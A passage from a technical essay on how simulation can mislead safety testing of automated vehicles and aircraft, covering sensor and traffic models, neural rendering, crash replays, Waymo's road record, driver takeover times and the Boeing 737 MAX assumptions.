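| Dirt | Mud or drops on the sensor cover blur or block part of the view | Repeat a detection test with a known amount of dirt on the cover |
| Ageing | Covers get scratched, lasers weaken and mountings shift | Compare sensors from high-mileage cars with new ones |

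For all of these effects, engineers can place a target at measured distances, reproduce the arrangement in the simulator, and compare the real and simulated distances at which the detector first recognises the target. In the dry braking scenario, each metre of late detection reduces the 5.9 m margin by a metre.

Researchers have worked on sensors more than on most other parts of the problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the reality gap and counted 84 that deal only with perception. Twenty-eight studies try to reduce the gap by modelling the physics of sensors, half of them for lidar alone and only five for radar alone. One of the 28 fitted its models of lidar and road spray to real measurements. These counts measure research activity and are weak evidence of how accurate the resulting models are.

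### Why a detector reacts to differences that people miss

A person looking at a simulated street checks whether the shapes and colours seem right, but a neural network adds up weighted pixel values, so tiny differences across an image can have a large combined effect.

Suppose a very simple detector adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, and reports a pedestrian when the total exceeds 5. If every pixel changes by one brightness level out of 255, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, nobody would see the difference. But the total rises by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, which is enough to make the detector report a pedestrian where there is none. If the changes went up and down at random, they would mostly cancel and typically shift the total by about 0.1.

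A simulator's errors are rarely random in this sense. Every image may lack the same sensor noise or have the same overly sharp edges. Real networks apply many layers of such sums, and training on real photographs does not teach them to ignore a pattern that all the photographs share. If simulated images lack that pattern, the network may recognise simulated pedestrians later than real ones, which leads to false alarms, or earlier, which leads to false confidence.

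To check whether a detector responds to simulated data as it does to real data, engineers need to run it on matched pairs, each consisting of a real recording and a simulated copy of the same scene. Asking people whether the images look realistic will not reveal a difference in the detector's response. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a lidar comparison that controlled the scenario and the movement of the actors, so that differences in the results could be traced to the sensing. If the detector's outputs differ, engineers still need a closed-loop test to find out whether the difference changes the verdict.

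### Objects and conditions that nobody put in

A simulator contains only the objects and conditions that its makers thought of or copied. A search can combine these in billions of ways, but if the simulator has no setting for standing water, none of the combinations includes a flood, and the simulated results do not show that floods are missing.

An object or condition missing from the simulator shows up only when something happens in reality that the simulator cannot reproduce. Engineers can look for such cases by trying to rebuild events from incident reports and unselected driving logs. If they cannot rebuild an event, they have found an object or condition to add. They also need to compare the simulated surroundings with the real ones each time the operational domain changes, for instance when a robotaxi service moves to another city.

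### The lunar landing of 2023

The Japanese company ispace changed the operational domain of its first Moon lander after reviewing the design. The lander crashed on 26 April 2023, Japanese time, and ispace (2023) published its analysis a month later.

The lander tracked its altitude in two ways. An inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration, let the onboard computer calculate how far the lander had moved. A laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground. Company executives said in a briefing reported by SpaceNews that the two altitudes agreed early in the descent. Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and the rangefinder correctly measured a sudden increase in altitude.

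The software included a filter that rejected any altitude reading too far from its own estimate. The company had added it to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder broke down. As a hypothetical example, if the filter allowed a difference of 1 km and the reading jumped to 7 km when the estimate was 4 km, the filter would reject the reading. The estimate would remain uncorrected, so the next reading would also differ from it by about 3 km and be rejected too. The real filter likewise blocked the rangefinder's data from then on.

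The lander slowed as planned to less than 1 m/s, but it was still about 5 km up when its computer estimated its altitude as zero. ispace does not explain how a 3 km cliff led to a 5 km error. The lander continued down at about 1 m/s until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the ground at more than 100 m/s, according to SpaceNews. This is consistent with a fall from 5 km in lunar gravity, which would end at about 127 m/s.

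The original landing site was Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. After completing the critical design review in February 2021, ispace moved the landing to Atlas Crater to make the mission more valuable to itself and its customers. The company says this change was a major contributing factor in the failure because it affected the plan for verifying the software. Engineers had run many landing simulations, but these "did not adequately incorporate the lunar environment on the navigation route". The American firm Draper had developed the software, but Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, accepted the blame on ispace's behalf and linked the failure to the requirements it had given Draper.

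This filter's weakness appears only over ground with a large enough step in height. In simulations over a plain, the filter would seem only to improve safety, because it removes bad readings from a broken rangefinder and has nothing to remove when the rangefinder works. Engineers could have exposed the weakness by simulating the descent over the measured terrain of the new route with a working rangefinder, and checking whether the filter rejected any readings. The terrain had to include the approach as well as the landing site, because the rim lay on the approach.

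### The robotaxi recalls of 2026

Two American robotaxi companies recalled their driving software in 2026 after cars drove into conditions they should have avoided. Manufacturers report such recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which publishes the reports.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation Waymo driving systems. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. According to the report, the defect is that the car may slow but not stop in this situation on faster roads, which creates a risk of losing control.

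On the same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could operate, using weather-related controls and changes to their maps. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The restrictions were an interim remedy that kept the cars away from places likely to flood while Waymo developed a final one. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing the final remedy.

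Despite the interim measures, several Waymo cars got stuck in floodwater during a storm in Atlanta later in May, and one needed recovery. A passenger told the city's newspaper that her car had got stuck three times and had entered one flooded road at normal speed. According to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Waymo said the flooding had begun before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory, though such alerts were only one of its inputs. Semafor reported in *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) that the company suspended service in six US cities after that week's storms. In November it paused service in San Francisco because several cars could not get through flooded streets and blocked traffic, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

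The other company, Zoox, recalled the software on 105 vehicles because in certain situations it may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The report describes a single event on 20 June 2026. An unoccupied Zoox car approached a fire where heavy smoke hid the emergency scene and no cones closed off the road. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote staff member, and the first responders put out cones.

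Zoox found no other event of this kind and no injuries. In the version NHTSA received on 8 July, the company promised a software update. It released the update on 15 July, according to the amended version of 16 July.

None of these recall documents mentions simulation, and the cause field is blank in Waymo's report and in both versions of Zoox's. The documents therefore do not show whether either company had simulated such conditions or, if it had, what the result was.

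Other developers can still turn both events into scenarios. A flood scenario must specify the water's depth and the depth at which the car should refuse to enter, since a car can detect water and still respond wrongly. A smoke scenario needs people and fire engines hidden behind the smoke, and sensor models in which smoke weakens the camera and lidar signals.

### Rebuilding streets from driving logs

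Engineers can also add missing content by copying it from recordings. Neural rendering turns a driving log into a simulated street that the system under test can drive through. The log contains camera images, the position from which the camera took each one, and often lidar data. A program adjusts a model of the street until its pictures from those positions match the recorded images. The simulator can then draw the view from other positions.

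One widely used version, Gaussian splatting, builds the street from very many soft, partly transparent blobs, each with a position, size, colour and opacity. To colour a pixel, the program blends the blobs that lie behind it, starting with the nearest. With two blobs of brightness c₁ and c₂ and opacity α₁ and α₂, the pixel's brightness is:

C = α₁c₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂c₂

If the nearer blob has a brightness of 200 and an opacity of 0.6, and the one behind it has a brightness of 50 and is fully opaque, the pixel gets 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140. A single opaque blob with a brightness of 140 would give the same result. The two scenes look identical from the recorded position, but from a metre to the side, only the first has a translucent patch floating in front of the background. Recordings from more positions rule out more of the incorrect reconstructions, but one drive along one lane provides few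 views from further left or right, and none of anything that stayed hidden behind a parked van.

The reliability of a reconstructed street therefore depends on what the car does in it. Braking in its lane keeps the car's sensors close to the recorded positions, but if it swerves two metres to the left, the simulator has to generate views for which the log contains little data. The reconstruction also keeps the weather and light of the original drive. Making the road look wet does not lower its friction unless someone also changes the friction value.

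Developers commonly test a reconstruction by holding back some of the recorded images and measuring how closely the program reproduces them. Because these images come from the same drive, the test gives little indication of how accurate the views would be if the simulated car swerved off the recorded path. Average image error can also hide important mistakes. In a typical wide-angle image of 1920 × 1080 pixels, a pedestrian 25 m away covers roughly 68 × 20 pixels, less than 0.1% of the total, so leaving the pedestrian out would barely change the average. A better test is to record the same street again from the neighbouring lane, generate the same views from the first recording, and run the detector on both the real and generated images.

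### Generated worlds

A generative model can produce a street that no car has recorded. Waymo (2026) describes its World Model as an adaptation of Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

Engineers can prescribe how the car drives, which lets them replay a recorded event with a different manoeuvre. They can also change the layout, including the traffic signals and other road users, or specify the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have collected.

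Waymo argues that its World Model overcomes a weakness of reconstruction methods such as Gaussian splatting, which break down visibly when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one. The World Model fills in what the recording lacks, which is an advantage for testing a swerve. But it fills the gaps with what its training makes plausible, and the real street may have looked different. Waymo also acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, and offers a more efficient version of the model for them.

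The announcement presents example scenes as evidence, including a tornado and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, but gives no measurements of accuracy. The flood scene dates from February 2026, two months before the event that led to the recall. The recall documents do not state whether Waymo had run the recalled software in a similar scene.

Published research offers limited help. Lambertenghi and colleagues found six studies that used neural rendering to reduce the reality gap and 14 that used diffusion models, a common type of image and video generator. Of the 235 studies they mapped, only 61 reported measurements in more than one of four categories (sensor agreement, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). They stress that a smaller discrepancy does not by itself show that simulated and real tests give the same verdict. The mapping excludes industrial reports,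 so developers may have better evidence that they have not published in peer-reviewed form.

A generated scene can look convincing and still lead to the wrong test result. For example, the camera image may show a pedestrian at 25 m while the lidar data put the same pedestrian at 28 m. If the road allows braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 25.5 m to stop, so whether it passes depends on which sensor its software relies on. The pedestrian may also walk at 1.0 m/s in the generated video where a real one would walk at 1.4 m/s. After two seconds, their positions differ by 0.8 m, which can decide whether the pedestrian is in the car's path.

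A flood is even harder to simulate, because water 5 cm deep and water 50 cm deep can look almost the same from above. The test result depends on the water's depth and its force against the wheels. Images and lidar points contain neither, so a separate physical model has to supply both. The announcement does not describe how the World Model's scenes connect to such a model.

Developers can check a generator against recordings that were not in its training data. They can feed it the camera video from a real drive and compare the lidar data it generates with what the car's lidar measured. This comparison works for ordinary streets, and for rain or fog if the fleet has driven in them. Developers cannot use it for scenes that no lidar has recorded, such as a tornado, although such scenes are the main reason for using a generator. They can also generate the same scenario many times and see whether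 the test result changes.

### How often each condition occurs

Even if every simulated run is accurate, the set of runs can misrepresent the real world. Testers have to decide what share of runs take place in rain, at night or in fog, and those shares affect the estimated overall failure rate.

Combinations of conditions are particularly easy to get wrong. Suppose it rains during 10% of driving hours and is dark during 30%. If the testers choose rain and darkness independently, 3% of their runs are wet nights. In a city where half the rain falls in the dark, the true share is 5%. Each condition has the right frequency, but the tests contain too few wet nights, when roads are slippery and pedestrians in dark coats are hard to see.

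An error in the mix of simulated conditions does not show in any individual test verdict. Testers can find it by comparing the frequency of conditions and their combinations in the simulation with weather records and driving logs for the same city, season and time of day. But the logs are also biased. If a company suspends service in nine out of ten floods, its cars will record roughly a tenth of the flooded roads they would otherwise have met. That frequency is right for as long as the restriction lasts, but it will be far too low once the company lifts it.

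The cause of a condition also matters, because weather records do not include floods from burst water mains, which can happen on a dry day without warning. When AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to flooding unrelated to weather, the company did not answer.

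## Modelling other road users

Unlike rain, other drivers react to what the car under test does, such as braking. Testers can simulate them by replaying recorded traffic, writing rules for their behaviour, or training driver models on recordings.

### Replayed traffic

Suppose another car follows 18 m behind the braking car from the earlier example, also at 15 m/s. Both cars brake at 7 m/s², so they have the same braking distance, and the gap shrinks only by the distance the follower covers before its driver reacts.

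| Follower's reaction | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After 1.0 s | 15 m | Stops with 3 m to spare |
| After 1.4 s | 21 m | Hits the car at 6.5 m/s (23 km/h) |
| Never (replayed) | Does not brake | Hits the car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) |

The replayed follower comes from a log in which the car ahead never braked, so it keeps driving at 15 m/s. Any driver who reacted within 18/15 = 1.2 s would have stopped in time. If the real driver would have reacted that quickly, the simulated collision is a false alarm.

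In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) warn that replay makes other road users look much more aggressive than they are. Replay can also make the car under test seem safer than it is. If a cyclist in the log braked to avoid the original car, the replayed cyclist brakes at the same moment, so the car under test can pull out without checking for the cyclist and still pass the test.

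Both errors grow as the simulated car's motion diverges from the recorded car's. After one second of braking at 7 m/s², the simulated car is 3.5 m behind its position in the log. Testers can measure this distance in every run and disregard the verdicts of runs where it becomes large.

### Rule-based drivers

A rule-based driver calculates its next action from the current situation. A common rule for following another car is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets the follower's acceleration:

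acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d/s)²]

d = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

Here v is the follower's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants to reach, s the gap to the car ahead and d the gap the driver wants. The gap d consists of a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T, and an extra amount that grows with Δv, the speed at which the follower is closing in. The constant a is the maximum acceleration, and b is a comfortable deceleration.

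With v₀ = 25 m/s, T = 1 s, s₀ = 2 m and a = b = 1.5 m/s², the follower's desired gap in the example is 2 + 15 = 17 m, and its actual gap is 18 m. Its acceleration is 1.5 × (1 − 0.13 − 0.89) = −0.03 m/s², so it holds its speed almost exactly. When the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s², Δv rises at once. The formula contains no reaction time, so within 0.2 s the follower is braking at more than 1 m/s². It never brakes harder than 6 m/s² and ends up about 2 m behind the car ahead.

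A simulator whose other drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) can pass a car that brakes hard for no good reason, because the simulated drivers never run into it. A real driver who takes 1.4 s to react could crash into it. Montali and colleagues call the simulated drivers overly accommodating.

Testers can add a reaction delay to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), but giving every driver the same average delay can hide collisions. Suppose a following driver who takes more than 1.2 s to react will collide, and 20% of drivers take that long. Drawing a reaction time for each run from the range found among drivers produces a collision in about one run in five, while using an average of 1.0 s in every run produces none. The basic IDM also controls only speed, so lane changes and swerves need further rules.

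### Agents learned from driving logs

A learned traffic agent is a neural network or other model that testers fit to recorded driving. At each step it computes its next movement from the positions of nearby road users, so it can respond to the car under test. It can also learn habits that nobody has written down as rules, such as edging forward at a junction.

A driver model that fits recorded driving well may not behave sensibly when it drives by itself. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes a test of a driver model from the research literature. The researchers fitted the model to each of 3,279 real lane changes on fairly busy motorways, then had it drive in the same situations. It crashed or left the road in 41.7% of them. The model is old, and the result applies only to that design.

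Waymo set up the Open Sim Agents Challenge in 2023 to let researchers compare simulated road users. Competitors receive about one second of recorded traffic and submit 32 different continuations, each eight seconds long. A scene can contain up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and the simulated agents must update their actions ten times a second.

The score does not require agents to copy the recording, since a real driver could reasonably have done several things. It measures how probable the recorded behaviour was, judging by the 32 continuations. For example, if 8 of the 32 give a car roughly the speed it had in the log, that moment scores about 8/32 = 0.25 for speed. Montali and colleagues calculate nine such measures:

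- speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration;
- distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions;
- distance to the edge of the road, and leaving the road.

The final score is a weighted average of the nine measures, with collisions and road departures counting double. Agents that produce varied futures do better than agents that repeat their best guess 32 times. Even an exact copy of the recorded traffic scored only 0.722 in 2023, because real speeds vary from moment to moment and each moment is scored separately.

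Scores from different years are hard to compare because the scoring has changed. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) reports 0.517 for that year's winner, which Montali and colleagues list at 0.645 under a later version of the scoring. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator, scored 0.653 on the 2024 challenge.

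*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that agents trained only by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.68, and that keeping them close to human driving during training raised this to 0.725. An agent trained on 52 days of human driving scored highest, at 0.755, but collided more often than the self-play agents and completed fewer of its trips.

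### Why a good score says little about rare conflicts

If one test scene in a thousand contains a near miss, and the agents score 0 on it instead of their usual 0.75, their average falls from 0.750 to 0.749. The gap between the two best agents in the 2026 comparison is 40 times as large as this drop, so a ranking by average score would hardly show that one of them fails in every near miss.

The double weight on collisions does not solve this, because agents get full marks on that measure by never colliding in a scene that ended without a collision. Several teams in 2023 therefore designed their agents to avoid collisions wherever possible. Montali and colleagues point out that distracted drivers exist and that Waymo's dataset contains few rare conflicts. They also describe a method that discards simulated futures containing collisions. This method may remove crashes that the car under test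 caused, making the car look safer than it is.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, tested a leading learned model in a scenario where an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane. The model reproduced human reactions poorly, which they attribute partly to its training data containing too few critical situations.

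Testers who want to use learned agents in emergency scenarios should therefore score them on near misses alone. They can compare when simulated and real drivers start to brake, how hard they brake, and whether they swerve. Even then, the challenge represents agents as boxes with a position and a heading, so a police officer waving traffic through a red light looks the same as any other pedestrian standing in the road.

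### Human drivers as a yardstick

Testers also use driver models in place of the car under test. If a modelled human avoids a collision, testers can expect the automated car to avoid it too.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains two models of a competent and careful driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models separate preventable situations, in which the automated car must avoid a crash, from unpreventable ones. They cover three motorway situations, such as a cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves in close ahead. Both models can brake but not steer.

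The first model, the competent and careful driver model, uses fixed thresholds. The simulated driver notices a cut-in when the other car has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, then takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and 0.75 s to start braking. If a collision is less than 2 s away at that point, the driver brakes, reaching a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 s.

The fixed delay of 1.15 s suits a slow cut-in better than a fast one. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has 0.85 m between its side and the line. When the modelled driver starts to brake, the car is 0.1 m over the line if it drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, and 1.25 m over if it drifts at 1.5 m/s.

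The second model, the fuzzy safety model, predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the danger. It decelerates at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is close.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models on 38 real cut-ins that nearly ended in a crash. The events came from a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers. The researchers removed each driver's emergency braking from the reconstruction, kept the car's speed constant, and used the model to determine when to brake. The car cutting in repeated its recorded path, which is less of a problem than it would be for a following car, because drivers mostly respond to what is ahead of them.

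| | Real drivers | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median start of braking | Reference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes in 38 events | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The first model's three crashes all involved a fast sideways movement. The second model sometimes braked for small movements within the next lane, and once for a car two lanes away.

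The sample favours the human drivers because Olleja and colleagues used only near-crashes that the driver had avoided by braking, and left out distracted drivers. Even so, a model that defines what a careful driver can prevent should not crash in situations where ordinary volunteers avoided crashing. Regulators who rely on the slow model may approve a car that reacts worse than a person. The over-cautious model can class a crash as preventable when no human could have prevented it.

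Regulators may not settle on one model. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists a proposal for UN guidance that would use the competent and careful driver as a general standard of comparison. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply the standard, with no single method presumed to be better.

### The Reference Driver

Waymo and Delft University of Technology developed a more detailed model, the Reference Driver. In June 2026 Waymo announced that it uses the model to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. An older Waymo model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict and mainly predicts when that driver would react. The Reference Driver also simulates what a driver would choose to do and how that choice might change.

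Schumann and colleagues base it on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. The model repeats these steps:

1. It estimates the other car's distance and speed from how large the car looks and how fast it appears to grow. It misses growth below a threshold.
2. It imagines many possible paths for the other car, favouring those that obey traffic rules until the car breaks one.
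3. It adds up how badly its current plan fits these predictions.
4. When the total reaches a limit, it compares a restricted number of new plans and picks the best it finds.

In one run, the simulated driver follows a car at 15 m/s with a time gap of 1.5 s. The car ahead brakes, and the simulated driver takes 0.6 s to notice, another 0.6 s to accumulate enough evidence for a new plan, and 0.2 s to move its foot to the brake. The reaction time of 1.4 s is the sum of these delays rather than a preset value, and it changes with the urgency of the situation.

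The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car swerving into the lane. For the second situation, they compared the model with people in a driving simulator, with 21 or 22 people for each version. In the version where the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When the model could evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6% of runs.

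They then tested the model, without further adjustment, on a third situation, in which another car turns right at a red light without giving way. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 s of those of human drivers, which is good evidence that it is not merely fitted to the first two situations. But the test involved only one other car, which never responded to the driver. The model also varies less than real people do, and it cannot represent fog, glare or darkness.

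Waymo calls the Reference Driver a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver". The experiments support the narrower claim that it reacts much as the people in the studies did. Whether those people drove carefully enough to set the standard is a separate judgement. Waymo has an interest in that judgement and employs four of the seven authors. It has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can check the model.

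### Replaying crashes in simulation

Waymo published simulated crash results before its cars had driven many miles without a person at the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) combined real collisions with simulated ones. When a safety operator had taken over from the car, Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the operator had not.

These simulations need a model of other road users even when sensors recorded the whole event. The people in the recording responded to the operator's driving, and testers cannot tell from the log how they would have responded to the software's. For example, the operator may have accelerated away from a hazard when the software would have braked. The event then counts as a collision with the follower from the earlier example if the testers assume a reaction time of 1.4 s, but not if they assume 1.0 s.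 Such a result is more informative if the testers repeat the count for several reaction times.

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs fatal crashes between human drivers and replaces one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo car. The importance of the other driver's assumed reactions depends on which driver the Waymo car replaces. If it replaces a driver who ran a red light, it stops at the light and no conflict arises. When it takes the place of the driver who was hit, the outcome depends on when the other car becomes visible and whether that car brakes or swerves.

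*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) distinguishes avoiding a conflict from responding to one that has begun. It examines the response by comparing Waymo's car with NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, in reconstructed fatal collisions. Conflicts that the car avoids simply by stopping at red lights therefore don't mask a slow response in an emergency.

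### The record on the road

Waymo's cars have since driven enough to produce a crash record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas. It leaves out motorways, which Waymo did not use at the time.

Companies had to report even trivial contacts, but people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 Waymo crashes that met this test.

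| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

The overall reduction of 68% is well supported, though the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. Austin showed no reduction, but had only two crashes. The mix of cities does not explain the 68% figure, because at each city's human crash rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 192 crashes, three times the actual number.

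The figure for being hit from behind is the closest real-world check on the follower problem. It suggests that Waymo's braking does not surprise the drivers behind it unusually often, but it is based on 13 crashes, and the interval includes no difference. The injury figure partly reflects the fact that the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes.

According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo said the IIHS study confirmed its own analysis of its first 56.7 million driverless miles. The two analyses cover largely the same driving. Their agreement shows that the result does not depend on one way of counting, but it does not confirm the result on a second set of miles.

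A crash replay study measures the share of selected human crashes that the simulated car avoids, whereas the road record measures crashes per mile. A replay of human crashes cannot include a crash that only an automated car would cause, such as a rear-end collision after the car brakes for a false radar detection. The road record includes such crashes and reflects how everyone involved actually reacted, but it combines data from several years, during which the software changed.

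The two also differ in crash severity. Scanlon and colleagues studied fatal crashes, and Waymo had none in the period that Teoh and colleagues examined. At their human rate of 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, only 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of recording none over that distance, so the road record up to 2024 cannot confirm or refute a simulated result about fatal crashes.

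Some failures appear in neither kind of figure because they don't involve a collision. Streetsblog lists cases of driverless cars blocking emergency vehicles and illegally passing school buses, and reports that NHTSA warned in July of a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

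## Modelling how operators respond

Many automated systems hand control to a person when they reach a situation they cannot manage. To simulate the handover, testers need an operator model, which covers whether the person notices the request to take over, how long they take to act, and what they do.

In the braking example, suppose the car no longer brakes by itself. It is travelling at 15 m/s and signals the driver to take over when it is 60 m from the hazard. The driver brakes at 7 m/s². Braking takes 16.1 m, as before, so whether the car stops before the hazard depends on how far it travels before the driver brakes.

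| Driver's response | Distance before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After 2.0 s | 30.0 m | Stops in 46.1 m, with 13.9 m to spare |
| After 3.5 s | 52.5 m | Hits the hazard at 11 m/s (39 km/h) |
| None | Does not brake | Hits the hazard at 15 m/s (54 km/h) |

The car avoids the collision only if the driver responds within (60 − 16.1)/15 = 2.9 s. The driver can also respond promptly but wrongly. A driver who responds after 2.0 s but brakes at only 3 m/s² hits the hazard at 6.7 m/s.

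The operator's condition affects how they respond. Drowsiness slows their movements, and watching a machine for long periods can tire even an operator who is not sleepy. Operators who trust the system too much look away, and those who have heard many false alarms may ignore a real one. Heavy traffic adds to the workload, and when several alarms sound together, the operator first has to work out which one matters.

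### Why an average response time misleads

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists an experiment in which young drivers in light traffic took 2.58 s on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 0.97 s. A driver who takes 2.58 s stops the car in 54.8 m. If every simulated driver takes the average time, the car passes every run. Using the average hides the collisions, as it did for the drivers following the braking car.

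Real response times have a long upper tail, because they can't fall below zero but some people take far longer than average. A log-normal distribution has this shape. With the experiment's mean and standard deviation, it puts about 30% of drivers above 2.9 s, and all of them would hit the hazard. In medium traffic, the mean rose to 3.32 s and the standard deviation to 1.44 s, which raises that share to about 54%.

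These percentages illustrate the method and do not predict a crash rate. The drivers in the experiment had 7 s to respond, but the braking example allows 4 s, and people tend to act faster when they have less time.

A distribution of response times still omits people who never respond. Suppose 5% of drivers miss the request. With the light-traffic figures, about 33% of runs then end in a collision. Moving the request back to 120 m would give drivers 6.9 s. If their response times stayed the same, only about 0.2% of those who respond would be too slow, but the collision rate would be about 5.2% because of the drivers who miss the request.

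Asking even earlier would hardly reduce that figure, because nearly all the remaining collisions involve drivers who never respond. In those cases the car has to stop by itself. If the model had no branch for a missing response, it would predict a collision rate of 0.2% and the testers would see no need for an automatic stop.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared what the crews did with what Boeing had assumed pilots would do.

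The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a horizontal surface at the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted during manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one of the two angle sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Two cutout switches disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabilizer.

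Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. Its operator model included four assumptions:

- pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure;
- countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength;
- pilots act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls;
- trained crews follow the procedure they have memorised for the failure.

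These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. Boeing relied partly on them when it classed the failure as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements were.

Boeing also had pilots assess the failure in a flight simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. They wanted to study the pilots' response whatever the cause, so they did not simulate a specific one, such as a faulty angle sensor. As a result, the pilots did not receive the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off.

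| What the crew noticed | Boeing's simulator test | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Nose-down movement and heavier controls | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alert that the airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alert that the altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

The NTSB examined three flights on which a sensor failed in this way. On the first, a Lion Air crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer motor. He turned the motor back on, but the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and continued the flight, adjusting the stabilizer by hand. The stick shaker was active for the whole flight.

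The next crew to fly the aircraft, as Lion Air flight 610, faced the same fault. After they retracted the flaps for the last time, the nose-down movements occurred more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each one with the switches on the control wheel, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left angle-of-attack sensor read 59° higher than the right one. The captain partly countered the first nose-down movement and fully countered the second. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the stabilizer was still in a nose-down position, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight data show two brief electric adjustments of the stabilizer about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the motor was connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down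 once more.

The three crews each responded differently, and the NTSB found that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, the central step of the expected procedure, and the aircraft still crashed. An operator model that records only whether the crew used the switches would count this as a success, so the model also has to include when they used them and the aircraft's condition at the time.

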